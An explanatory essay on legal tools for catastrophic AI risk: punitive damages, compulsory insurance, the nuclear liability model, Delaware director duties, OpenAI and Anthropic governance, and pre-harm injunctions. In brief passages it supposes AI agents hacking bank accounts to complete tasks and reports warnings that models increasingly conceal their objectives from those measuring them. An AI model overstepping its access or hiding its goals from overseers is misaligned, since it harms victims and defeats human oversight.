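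A court would also have to decide which harms are too large to insure, since ordinary damages would cover the rest. Weil set the threshold at $1 trillion in his original paper, but he tells Filan that existing policies tend to cover only up to around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more insurance.

### Limits on punitive damages

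Courts could not make such awards under current law. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless, or was careful but held strictly liable, would not owe them. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was involved.

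A recklessness test would also tend to spare executives who sincerely thought extinction almost impossible, however dangerous their model was. Weil wants to drop the recklessness requirement in such cases. The award would then be more a charge for exposing other people to danger than a punishment, and legislators would probably have to authorise it.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court held that even this was grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties the law imposed for similar conduct.

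In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver, exposing him to a judgment far above his coverage. The Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is already substantial, an equal amount may be the limit.

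Suppose the victims of the smaller AI accident receive $100 million in compensation. Punitive damages of $810 billion would be 8,100 times that amount, and $11 billion would be about 110 times. If a court reduced both awards to nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages on either estimate. The experts' disagreement about extinction would no longer affect the award, but the developer's expected payment would be only $90 million for a risk that the worried expert valued at $81 billion.

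Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Extinction would have killed the plaintiffs too, but if its probability was one in a million and a life is worth $10 million, each plaintiff's expected loss was only $10.

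A state legislature can remove the recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limits on punishment. It might avoid those limits by charging developers for the danger without waiting for an accident. Trout suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and collect premiums for disasters that private insurers will not cover. The premiums would work like a tax on risk, and the limits would probably not apply to them. Officials would still have to decide whether the developer owed $81 billion or $1.1 billion.

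### Preventing the accident but not the danger

A developer that expects to pay enormous damages for a small accident will try hard to prevent small accidents, but it may do so without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose its agents occasionally hack bank accounts because they will do almost anything to finish a task. Blocking banking websites would stop the thefts and cost $2 million. Retraining the agents to be less reckless would stop the thefts and also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it would cost $500 million. The company would presumably block the websites, and the public would lose the early warning that the thefts provided.

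Weil would therefore have the court also ask how much the uninsurable risk would have fallen if the developer had taken costly measures to avoid this particular harm. The larger the reduction, the larger the punitive damages. In the bank example, the cheapest way to stop the thefts does nothing about the larger danger, so the court would add little or nothing. Punitive damages would then no longer encourage the company to suppress the warning, but the company would pay nothing for the catastrophic risk either. On the other hand, testing which fix would have prevented which failure is much easier than estimating the probability of extinction.

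Companies can also suppress evidence after an accident. When the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant sued the manufacturer over the 1979 accident, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. If an AI developer faced a possible award of $810 billion, it would pay a great deal for a quick, confidential settlement, and the victims would have good reason to accept.

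### What insurers will cover

Insurance lets a company replace a small chance of ruin with a yearly premium. It would be of limited use for the punitive damages Weil proposes, because states such as California and New York generally do not allow insurers to pay them.

Developers can insure more easily against ordinary claims. Some buy errors and omissions cover, which pays when faulty software causes a client a loss. General liability policies cover injuries and property damage, and a few cyber policies may pay out if an AI system creates a security weakness. In 2025, Trout found that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI mishaps seen so far, such as false information and copyright violations. Few of the policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

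Insurers have been closing that gap. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and established companies such as Munich Re have also begun to sell policies written specifically for AI, but Trout says these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower.

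The blackout victims would probably get nothing from these policies. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude critical infrastructure failure, war-like acts and nuclear harm. From conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would cover an AI catastrophe up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of roughly 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5% of the maximum payout. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover an AI catastrophe for well above $500 million.

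Regulators should be careful about treating such prices as neutral estimates of the danger. Insurers charge extra when they cannot estimate a risk, so a 10% premium does not mean that they see a 10% chance of disaster. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

### Making developers insure

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance against damages it would never have to pay, so legislators would probably have to make cover compulsory. Weil wants the required amount to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before training a model, a developer would need cover for the capabilities it expected, and before releasing it, cover for those found in tests. It could not train or release the model until an insurer had agreed to a policy it could afford. This would be most useful when the developer underestimates the danger,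 because a more cautious insurer would also have to approve the decision.

Suppose the $5 billion developer with the three safety programmes had to carry $20 billion of insurance, and its insurer could see which programme it used. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost $40 million and lower the premium by about $100 million, so the developer would do it. Moving to the comprehensive programme would cost another $150 million but save only $100 million, made up of $80 million in premium and $20 million in the developer's own expected loss, so the developer would not do it. The developer would need $32.5 billion of cover before that step paid for itself. Trout thinks that even a company with several very large policies could not get more than about $20 billion.

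The example assumes that the insurer can tell a good safety programme from a bad one. Insurers have sometimes been very good at this. American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied the government to require airbags. But an insurer saves money whenever its client wins a lawsuit, even if the client is no safer. Trout also describes cyber insurers that helped clients avoid liability by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information.

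Trout concludes that insurers reduce harm most when they specialise in their clients' industry and cover a few large clients against very large losses. He also wants liability to be clear and strict, so that an insurer gains more from preventing accidents than from arguing about fault. Competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety, because a rival can wait until a client is safer and then offer it a lower price.

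Trout would therefore require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusion for attacks on infrastructure. The large technology companies would not be allowed to insure themselves through subsidiaries, as they often do now. Ideally, the developers would jointly own the insurer, which would make it easier for them to share safety research and put pressure on careless members. If they refused to set one up, the government could force existing insurers to provide cover together, at a higher price. Trout expects much less from requiring many businesses to carry perhaps $100 million of cover, because he thinks insurers would sell limited policies and wait to see what went wrong.

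The $2 billion figure looks low for what he wants it to achieve. Together with the developer's own $5 billion in assets, it would put $7 billion at stake. The advanced programme would then reduce the expected loss by $35 million but cost $40 million, so the premium alone would not persuade the developer to buy it. The insurer would have to refuse cover without it, much as some cyber insurers already refuse clients without multi-factor authentication.

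Trout and Ramakrishnan consider different situations, so Trout's preference for strict liability need not contradict Ramakrishnan's argument. Negligence may work better when a developer has no insurance and could not pay for a disaster, while strict liability may work better when an insurer has billions of dollars at stake and can inspect the developer's work. A legislature should therefore choose the liability rule and the insurance requirement together.

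Insurers may also overlook the worst dangers. Trout finds that they have done fairly well at pricing risks they recognised, including nuclear accidents and ordinary cyberattacks. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic surprised them. Insurers also have more trouble reducing losses when criminals are involved, as in the blackout.

### The nuclear model

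American nuclear power has relied on compulsory insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits. The Act was meant to be temporary, but in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

The operator of a large reactor in the United States must buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, all operators of large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. The two layers total roughly $16 billion across around 95 reactors. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

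For a sufficiently serious accident, the Act in effect imposes strict liability by making operators give up the defence that they were careful. The operators' insurance also pays even if a supplier or designer was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which company made the mistake. The Three Mile Island accident was not serious enough to trigger strict liability, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

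Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure against them. He thinks raising the cap much above roughly $200 billion would not make developers more careful, though it would lead them to scale back their activity.

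The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy for AI. If five frontier developers had to supply the $15.8 billion that reactor operators would share, each would owe more than $3 billion. The maximum contribution is also the same for every reactor, however safe it is, so this part of the scheme does little to reward care. Congress added the shared contributions in 1975, but the operators set up an effective body to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

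### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, since victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster suggests how large those losses could be. Japan has put the compensation alone at more than ¥9 trillion, or roughly $60 billion, nearly four times what the American industry would have to pay. But Japan did not cap the plant owner's liability, and the government still had to finance the compensation because the owner could not.

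Estimates of the American subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000. Estimates of a subsidy for AI would probably vary even more, because frontier models lack the decades of operating records that reactors have.

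Opponents challenged the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). A trial judge thought the cap encouraged irresponsibility, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court reasoned that the government would still examine a plant's safety before licensing it and that the owner would suffer some of the largest losses in an accident. The second reason is weaker for AI, because a developer whose model helps cause a blackout still has its model and its data centres.

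Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so capping liability well above the developer's assets and requiring insurance up to that cap would put more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. An uninsured developer worth $50 billion expects to lose $50 million a year. If it had to insure up to a $200 billion cap, it would pay at least $200 million a year in premiums.

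That answer fails for the largest companies. A cap would cut the expected annual loss of a developer worth $800 billion from $800 million to $200 million. The answer also depends on insurers providing $200 billion of cover, ten times the most that Trout later thought a company could buy.

Trout also defends the cap because frontier AI may benefit many people who never pay for it, which would justify keeping premiums affordable. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is less sure that governments should use public money to support a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

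People who disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about how much a liability cap subsidizes developers. Someone who expects nothing worse than a $10 billion blackout would see no subsidy in a $200 billion cap, because no accident would reach it. Someone who takes extinction seriously would see a large subsidy, because nearly all the expected harm lies above the cap, where the developer would pay nothing.

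## Holding directors to a stricter duty

A few executives usually decide whether to release a model, and a board of directors appoints and supervises them. A stricter duty on these executives and directors could matter even when the company is too poor for damages to deter it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties, wherever the harm happens.

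### Decisions that courts leave alone

Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they act. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that they did both. The court won't ask whether the decision was wise unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption.

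Suppose the board of the company with the grid model spends an afternoon reviewing the testers' findings, hears engineers argue for and against a delay, and votes to release the model at once. A blackout follows, and the company loses $10 billion. Shareholders who sued over the vote would almost certainly lose, even if most experts would have voted to delay.

Directors who fail to prepare rarely pay damages. A court will find a breach of the duty of care only if they were grossly negligent, and since 1986 Delaware has let companies excuse directors from paying damages even then. Most large companies do. Companies cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages usually have to prove one of these.

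### The duty to keep watch

Directors can also be held liable for failing to watch for problems. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. The Delaware judge, William Allen, said directors must try in good faith to make sure news of such problems reaches them. But Wachtell Lipton's *The Delaware Supreme Court Refines the Rules of Risk Management* (2019) explains that directors are traditionally liable only for an "utter failure" to attempt this.

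Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors who have a reporting system can also be liable for consciously ignoring it. In either case, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their duty, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019).

Few such claims got far before *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria contaminated some of it, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had made, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to raise money on terms that hurt its shareholders. Willkie (2019) notes that the board had no committee for food safety. According to JD Supra, no rule required managers to tell the directors about food safety either, so managers decided for themselves whether to do so.

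In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware chief justice Strine (2019) let the shareholders' suit go ahead. He held that directors must try to stay informed about compliance issues critical to the business. The company argued that it had met regulators' requirements, but he thought this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

The next major case concerned Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the claims against the directors proceed. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) explains that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, claiming that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety and did not respond properly to warnings,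 including press reports about the crashes.

Both rulings came before any trial, and both cases settled, so neither court decided that a director had acted in bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) points out that oversight claims are still perhaps the hardest claims to win in corporate law.

Dangerous capabilities are to a frontier developer roughly what listeria was to Blue Bell. If the board in the example had no safety committee, never scheduled time to discuss safety, and had no rule requiring the testers' memo to reach it, shareholders would have a decent chance of getting past an early dismissal. If the board had all three safeguards, shareholders would have to show that it knowingly ignored the memo. They would need the board's minutes to show this. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right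 to inspect company records, mostly to formal documents, so they might never see an argument about safety in executives' emails.

The oversight duty therefore grows with the danger, but only to a limited extent. Directors must set up a way to learn about a critical risk and must respond to what they learn, but they do not have to choose a safer model, even if the danger is ten times larger.

### Whom the duty protects

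Directors who lose an oversight suit owe the money to their own company. JD Supra reports that the Boeing suit, which shareholders brought on the company's behalf, settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid that money to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

Directors can reach a different decision if they count harm to everyone rather than only harm to the company. In an earlier example, three more months of testing would cost the developer $60 million in profit and reduce the expected harm from a blackout by $100 million. Suppose the developer would have to pay for only half of that harm, because courts seldom compensate shops and factories for lost revenue. The tests would then leave society $40 million better off but shareholders $10 million worse off, so directors who looked only at the company's profit would skip them.

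Shareholders often own parts of many other companies, including some that a blackout would close. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should take losses to shareholders' other investments into account. The Court of Chancery disagreed, holding that directors serve shareholders only as owners of the company they direct.

A board that wanted to wait for the tests could still do so. It could say that a blackout would ruin the company's reputation, and a court would almost certainly accept this as a business judgment. Delaware law gives directors considerable freedom to protect people outside the company but seldom requires them to.

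The main exception is that directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if it would be profitable. This exception may matter a lot for AI. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the shareholders had not alleged that the board let the company break the law, and he found no bad faith.

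A court might see an AI developer with poor security in much the same way. But California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A board that knew the company was ignoring its framework and did nothing would be tolerating a breach of the law.

### Companies with a public purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

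In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

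A developer's conduct affects the man on the home ventilator, but his family could not sue the directors for neglecting his interests. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is 0.0002% of the shares, so even a small pension fund could bring the case.

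The fund would probably lose. The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. As long as experts disagree about the chance of a grid attack, a sensible person could approve either releasing the model or holding it back. So the legal form makes it easier for a cautious board to justify giving up the $10 million, but adds little legal risk for a careless board.

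### OpenAI's promises to humanity

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The charter is a statement of principles that a member of the public could not have sued to enforce. But OpenAI was then a non-profit, and state attorneys general can take action against a charity that abandons its purpose.

OpenAI's non-profit board kept control after the organisation set up a profit-making business in 2019. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had full legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out.

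In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can demand precautions and stop a release.

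These conditions impose a stricter duty than ordinary Delaware law. In the example of the three-month tests, OpenAI's directors could not count the $60 million of lost profit as a loss to shareholders. But they would still need to estimate the danger, and directors who honestly put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000 could release the model immediately. They could also argue that delay would hurt the mission by letting a less careful competitor get ahead. The Foundation and the corporation also began with nearly the same directors, so one is less likely to overrule the other.

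The law professor Jesse Fried thinks the restructuring does not solve the underlying problem, according to Fortune (2026). He and Idan Reiter have written about companies that let people charged with protecting the company's mission override investors. Fortune lists only three such companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's failed, and OpenAI's broke down in 2023.

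Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued to hold it to its original mission. He accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took less than two hours to conclude that he had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

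The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the claims were filed too late. The case therefore gives no guidance on what a promise to benefit humanity requires of directors. In practice, the two attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce that promise, and they can point to specific conditions.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to the company's filing, two groups share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds one share that elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold another, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the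 remaining directors.

Public shareholders hold the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

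The trustees could not block the grid model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace directors, who could then overrule the executives, but the model might be released before that happened. They would also need to know what the testers had found. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company before it went public, found that the company had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust's founding agreement was still secret.

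When Anthropic filed its S-1, the trust had four members: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On his reading, the founders and employees together could overrule them anyway.

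Directors elected by the trust owe the same duties as other directors of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's structure therefore relies on choosing cautious people, while OpenAI's conditions restrict what directors may consider. Neither company has both safeguards in full, because Anthropic's directors may still weigh profit against safety and no outside body comparable to the trust chooses OpenAI's directors.

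### Whether a public warning raises the duty

In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. A majority of a company's directors must sign such a filing. Shareholders could therefore argue that the warning made the directors' duty stricter.

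*Marchand* supports them. A court has to decide which risks are critical to a business, and a company that describes a risk in these terms can hardly call it peripheral. The signatures also help prove knowledge, which is usually the hardest part of an oversight claim. If the directors signed the warning and then never asked what the company's tests had found, a judge could reasonably infer bad faith.

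The directors would answer that a general warning is not notice of any particular problem. Courts look for more specific signs of trouble, such as a first crash or a failed inspection. In a 2009 case, shareholders said that Citigroup's directors had ignored public signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The court dismissed most of the claims because the oversight duty does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Taking risks with a powerful technology is a frontier developer's business, and Anthropic's investors knew that when they bought their shares.

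The directors have the better argument about the decision to release the model, but the shareholders are more convincing on the board's duty to pay attention to the risk. A board that had signed the warning and never discussed the testers' memo would be in serious legal trouble. If it had discussed the memo at length and released the model anyway, it would probably be safe, whether its members thought the risk was one in 500 or one in 100,000.

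The duty to pay attention is harder to meet at Anthropic because some of the information that reaches the board may depend on the systems it is supposed to be watching. The company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The filing warns that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure whether they are behaving as intended. A board that knew this and relied entirely on internal reports would have a weaker defence than one that also paid for outside tests.

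Bad faith, unlike negligence, depends on what directors actually knew, so a director who worries about a catastrophe is more exposed to liability than one who sincerely thinks it almost impossible. Under *Marchand*, a court can infer bad faith when directors make no effort at all to oversee an obviously critical risk, which reduces this difference.

A company selling shares to the public cannot easily protect its directors by dropping such warnings, because investors can sue if its filing leaves out a material risk. A private company has more freedom not to disclose these risks.

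### Loyalty to users

Some scholars argue that AI companies or their staff should owe duties directly to people outside the company. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, who know sensitive things about their clients and must not use that knowledge against them. Balkin argues that because users depend on online companies and cannot see what the companies do with their information, the companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

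Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a duty to users would divide directors' loyalties. Facebook's directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. A doctor's income does not ordinarily depend on working against her patients in this way. Khan and Pozen expect that the duty to users would either give way to profit or require changes so large that legislators should make them openly.

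Balkin replies that directors must always pursue profit within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to respect that duty just as they respect pollution limits. This answers the legal objection well, since Delaware law does not let directors break the law for profit. But it is weaker against the practical objection, because a company whose income depends on keeping people talking to a chatbot will interpret a duty of loyalty to those people as narrowly as it can.

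If tests showed that a companion chatbot kept lonely teenagers online by discouraging them from seeing friends, under a duty of this kind the company could not release it just because it was profitable. The duty would do little about the grid model, because the attacker is the user and the man on the ventilator may never have used the model. In later work Balkin proposes a separate duty towards the public, which he compares to the law of nuisance. That duty would require courts to weigh harms and benefits much as they do in negligence cases.

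### Professional standards

The rule for doctors that Choi prefers would let a developer follow any practice that a recognised part of its profession accepts. Suppose half of the respected safety engineers would have released the grid model with its existing safeguards and half would have waited. The developer could follow either group, so their disagreement would protect it however serious a danger the second group saw.

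In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma proposes changing who has power inside the company by requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. Their profession would set technical standards and discipline its own members. She argues that engineers now either don't know how to build safer systems or work for companies that tell them not to.

If the rules required a licensed engineer to approve each release, an engineer who thought the safeguards on the grid model were too weak could refuse, and could tell her managers that approving it might end her career. The company might then look for a more lenient engineer. A profession with clear standards could discipline that engineer for approving the model, but AI engineers so far agree on few such standards. A few companies also employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models, so they would have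 considerable influence over any standards the profession adopted.

### Making executives pay

Executives can already be personally liable to outsiders for torts they take part in, even while working for a company. The complaint in the Raine case names Altman as well as OpenAI. But plaintiffs generally have to show that the executive was directly involved in the wrong, which is difficult in a large company.

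American food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the problem to others, but he had the authority to prevent it. He was fined $250. Paul Kruse, who ran Blue Bell during the listeria outbreak, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the same law in 2023 and paid a $100,000 fine.

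Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, executives could be personally liable after certain catastrophes if their company had not used competent independent investigators. No executive could pay for a regional blackout, but the threat of liability could still affect their decisions. Suppose a chief executive has $200 million in company shares and $100 million elsewhere, and would earn a $2.5 million bonus for releasing a model on time. If the release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the company, her expected loss is $2 million in shares, which is less than the bonus, so she gains by going ahead. If personal liability would also cost her the other $100 million, her expected loss rises to $3 million and she does better to wait.

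Companies usually insure their executives against liability, which would remove most of this effect unless legislators prohibited such insurance. The executive could also escape the liability by hiring the investigators, which is what Ramakrishnan wants her to do. The immediate effect would therefore be that outside investigators inspect the grid model before its release. If they found the danger and she released the model anyway, she would not face this penalty, but victims could use the investigators' report against the company.

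An executive who could lose everything she owns, but receives only a small part of a model's benefits, may also hold back models that would do far more good than harm. Personal liability could affect who takes the job, because people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely would be more reluctant to run a frontier developer on those terms than people who think one is almost impossible.

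## Restricting an activity before any harm has occurred

Paying damages or punishing executives cannot undo a disaster, so people who fear irreversible harm may ask a court to stop the activity in advance. In March 2008 two men in Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together at very high energies.

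### The suits against the collider

Sancho and Wagner feared that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also suggested that the planet might turn into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter, or that hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles might start a runaway reaction. The government answered that a safety report from CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, had found no basis for concern, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008).

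Judge Helen Gillmor decided the case without ruling on the physics. Sancho and Wagner had not properly served CERN with their complaint, so she considered only their claims against the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on a statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Gillmor held that it did not apply, because the United States had paid only $531 million of the $5.84 billion cost and had no vote in running the collider. She also held that European policy documents on precaution were not part of American law, and that the debate belonged in politics.

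In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds, holding that Wagner lacked standing. Standing in federal court requires a personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling would probably prevent or put right. The judges found that Wagner met none of these requirements, because he had only a "speculative fear of future harm", the American government did not control the collider, and an order against the government would not have stopped CERN.

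Opponents also failed in Europe. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that a Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty makes CERN immune, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to ruling on the merits in February 2010. It held that a plaintiff must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the feared disaster, however large, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a terrible enough outcome.

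### What it takes to get an injunction

A plaintiff with standing must still persuade the judge to grant an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The Supreme Court set out the modern federal test for temporary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it might hurt whales. The plaintiff must show that he will probably win the case and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours him, and that the order is in the public interest. A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, so the test, read literally, rules out an injunction based on a 10% chance of disaster, however large the disaster.

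An older case, *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), is more favorable to plaintiffs. A Kentucky coal company was removing the coal pillars that supported its mine, beneath a mountainside above a railway, and the railway feared a landslide. The experts who testified were evenly split on whether there was a danger. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a slide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. A federal appeals court reversed his decision, declaring that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

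Johnson relies heavily on this case because the judges acted on a small chance of deaths while the experts disagreed. But the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip somewhat, and the railway had its own track below. The phrase "at whatever odds" also cannot be taken literally, because trains kill people too and no court would close the railways.

Courts seldom forbid carelessness before it injures anyone. A careless driver can drive all day without hitting anything, and a pedestrian who fears being hit doesn't know which driver to sue. Legislators usually address such dangers with traffic laws and safety codes. Johnson thinks courts should step in when no such rules exist and the possible harm is extreme.

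### Judging the experts instead of the science

A judge in the collider case could not have checked the physics. The usual tests for expert evidence would not have helped much either, since the plaintiffs' theory could be confirmed only if the collider destroyed the Earth. Cost-benefit analysis worked no better. When Johnson slightly changed two guesses in Posner's calculation for an earlier collider, a loss of $100 million became a gain of $1.1 billion.

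He proposes that the judge instead ask how far to trust the people who say the activity is safe. The judge could examine, for example, how well their earlier assurances have lasted. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that the new collider might. Physicists then said that any black hole would evaporate, until a leading expert on evaporation questioned the theory in 2004 and CERN stopped relying on it. CERN's 2008 argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and the data on five of them came from a single paper.

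The judge would also consider whether the safety analysis might contain an ordinary mistake. If the analysts report a risk of *a*, there is a chance *f* that their work is seriously wrong, and the risk is *b* if it is, then the overall risk is

(1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*.

Suppose the developer of the model that can attack a power grid reports a one in a million chance of a blackout. If one in 100 such analyses is badly wrong, and the chance of a blackout in those cases is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about eleven times the reported figure.

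Finally, Johnson would look at the organisation. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as loose foam for the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Physicists who doubted the collider's safety might have feared for their careers. A court can examine such matters with its usual tools, such as internal documents and cross-examination.

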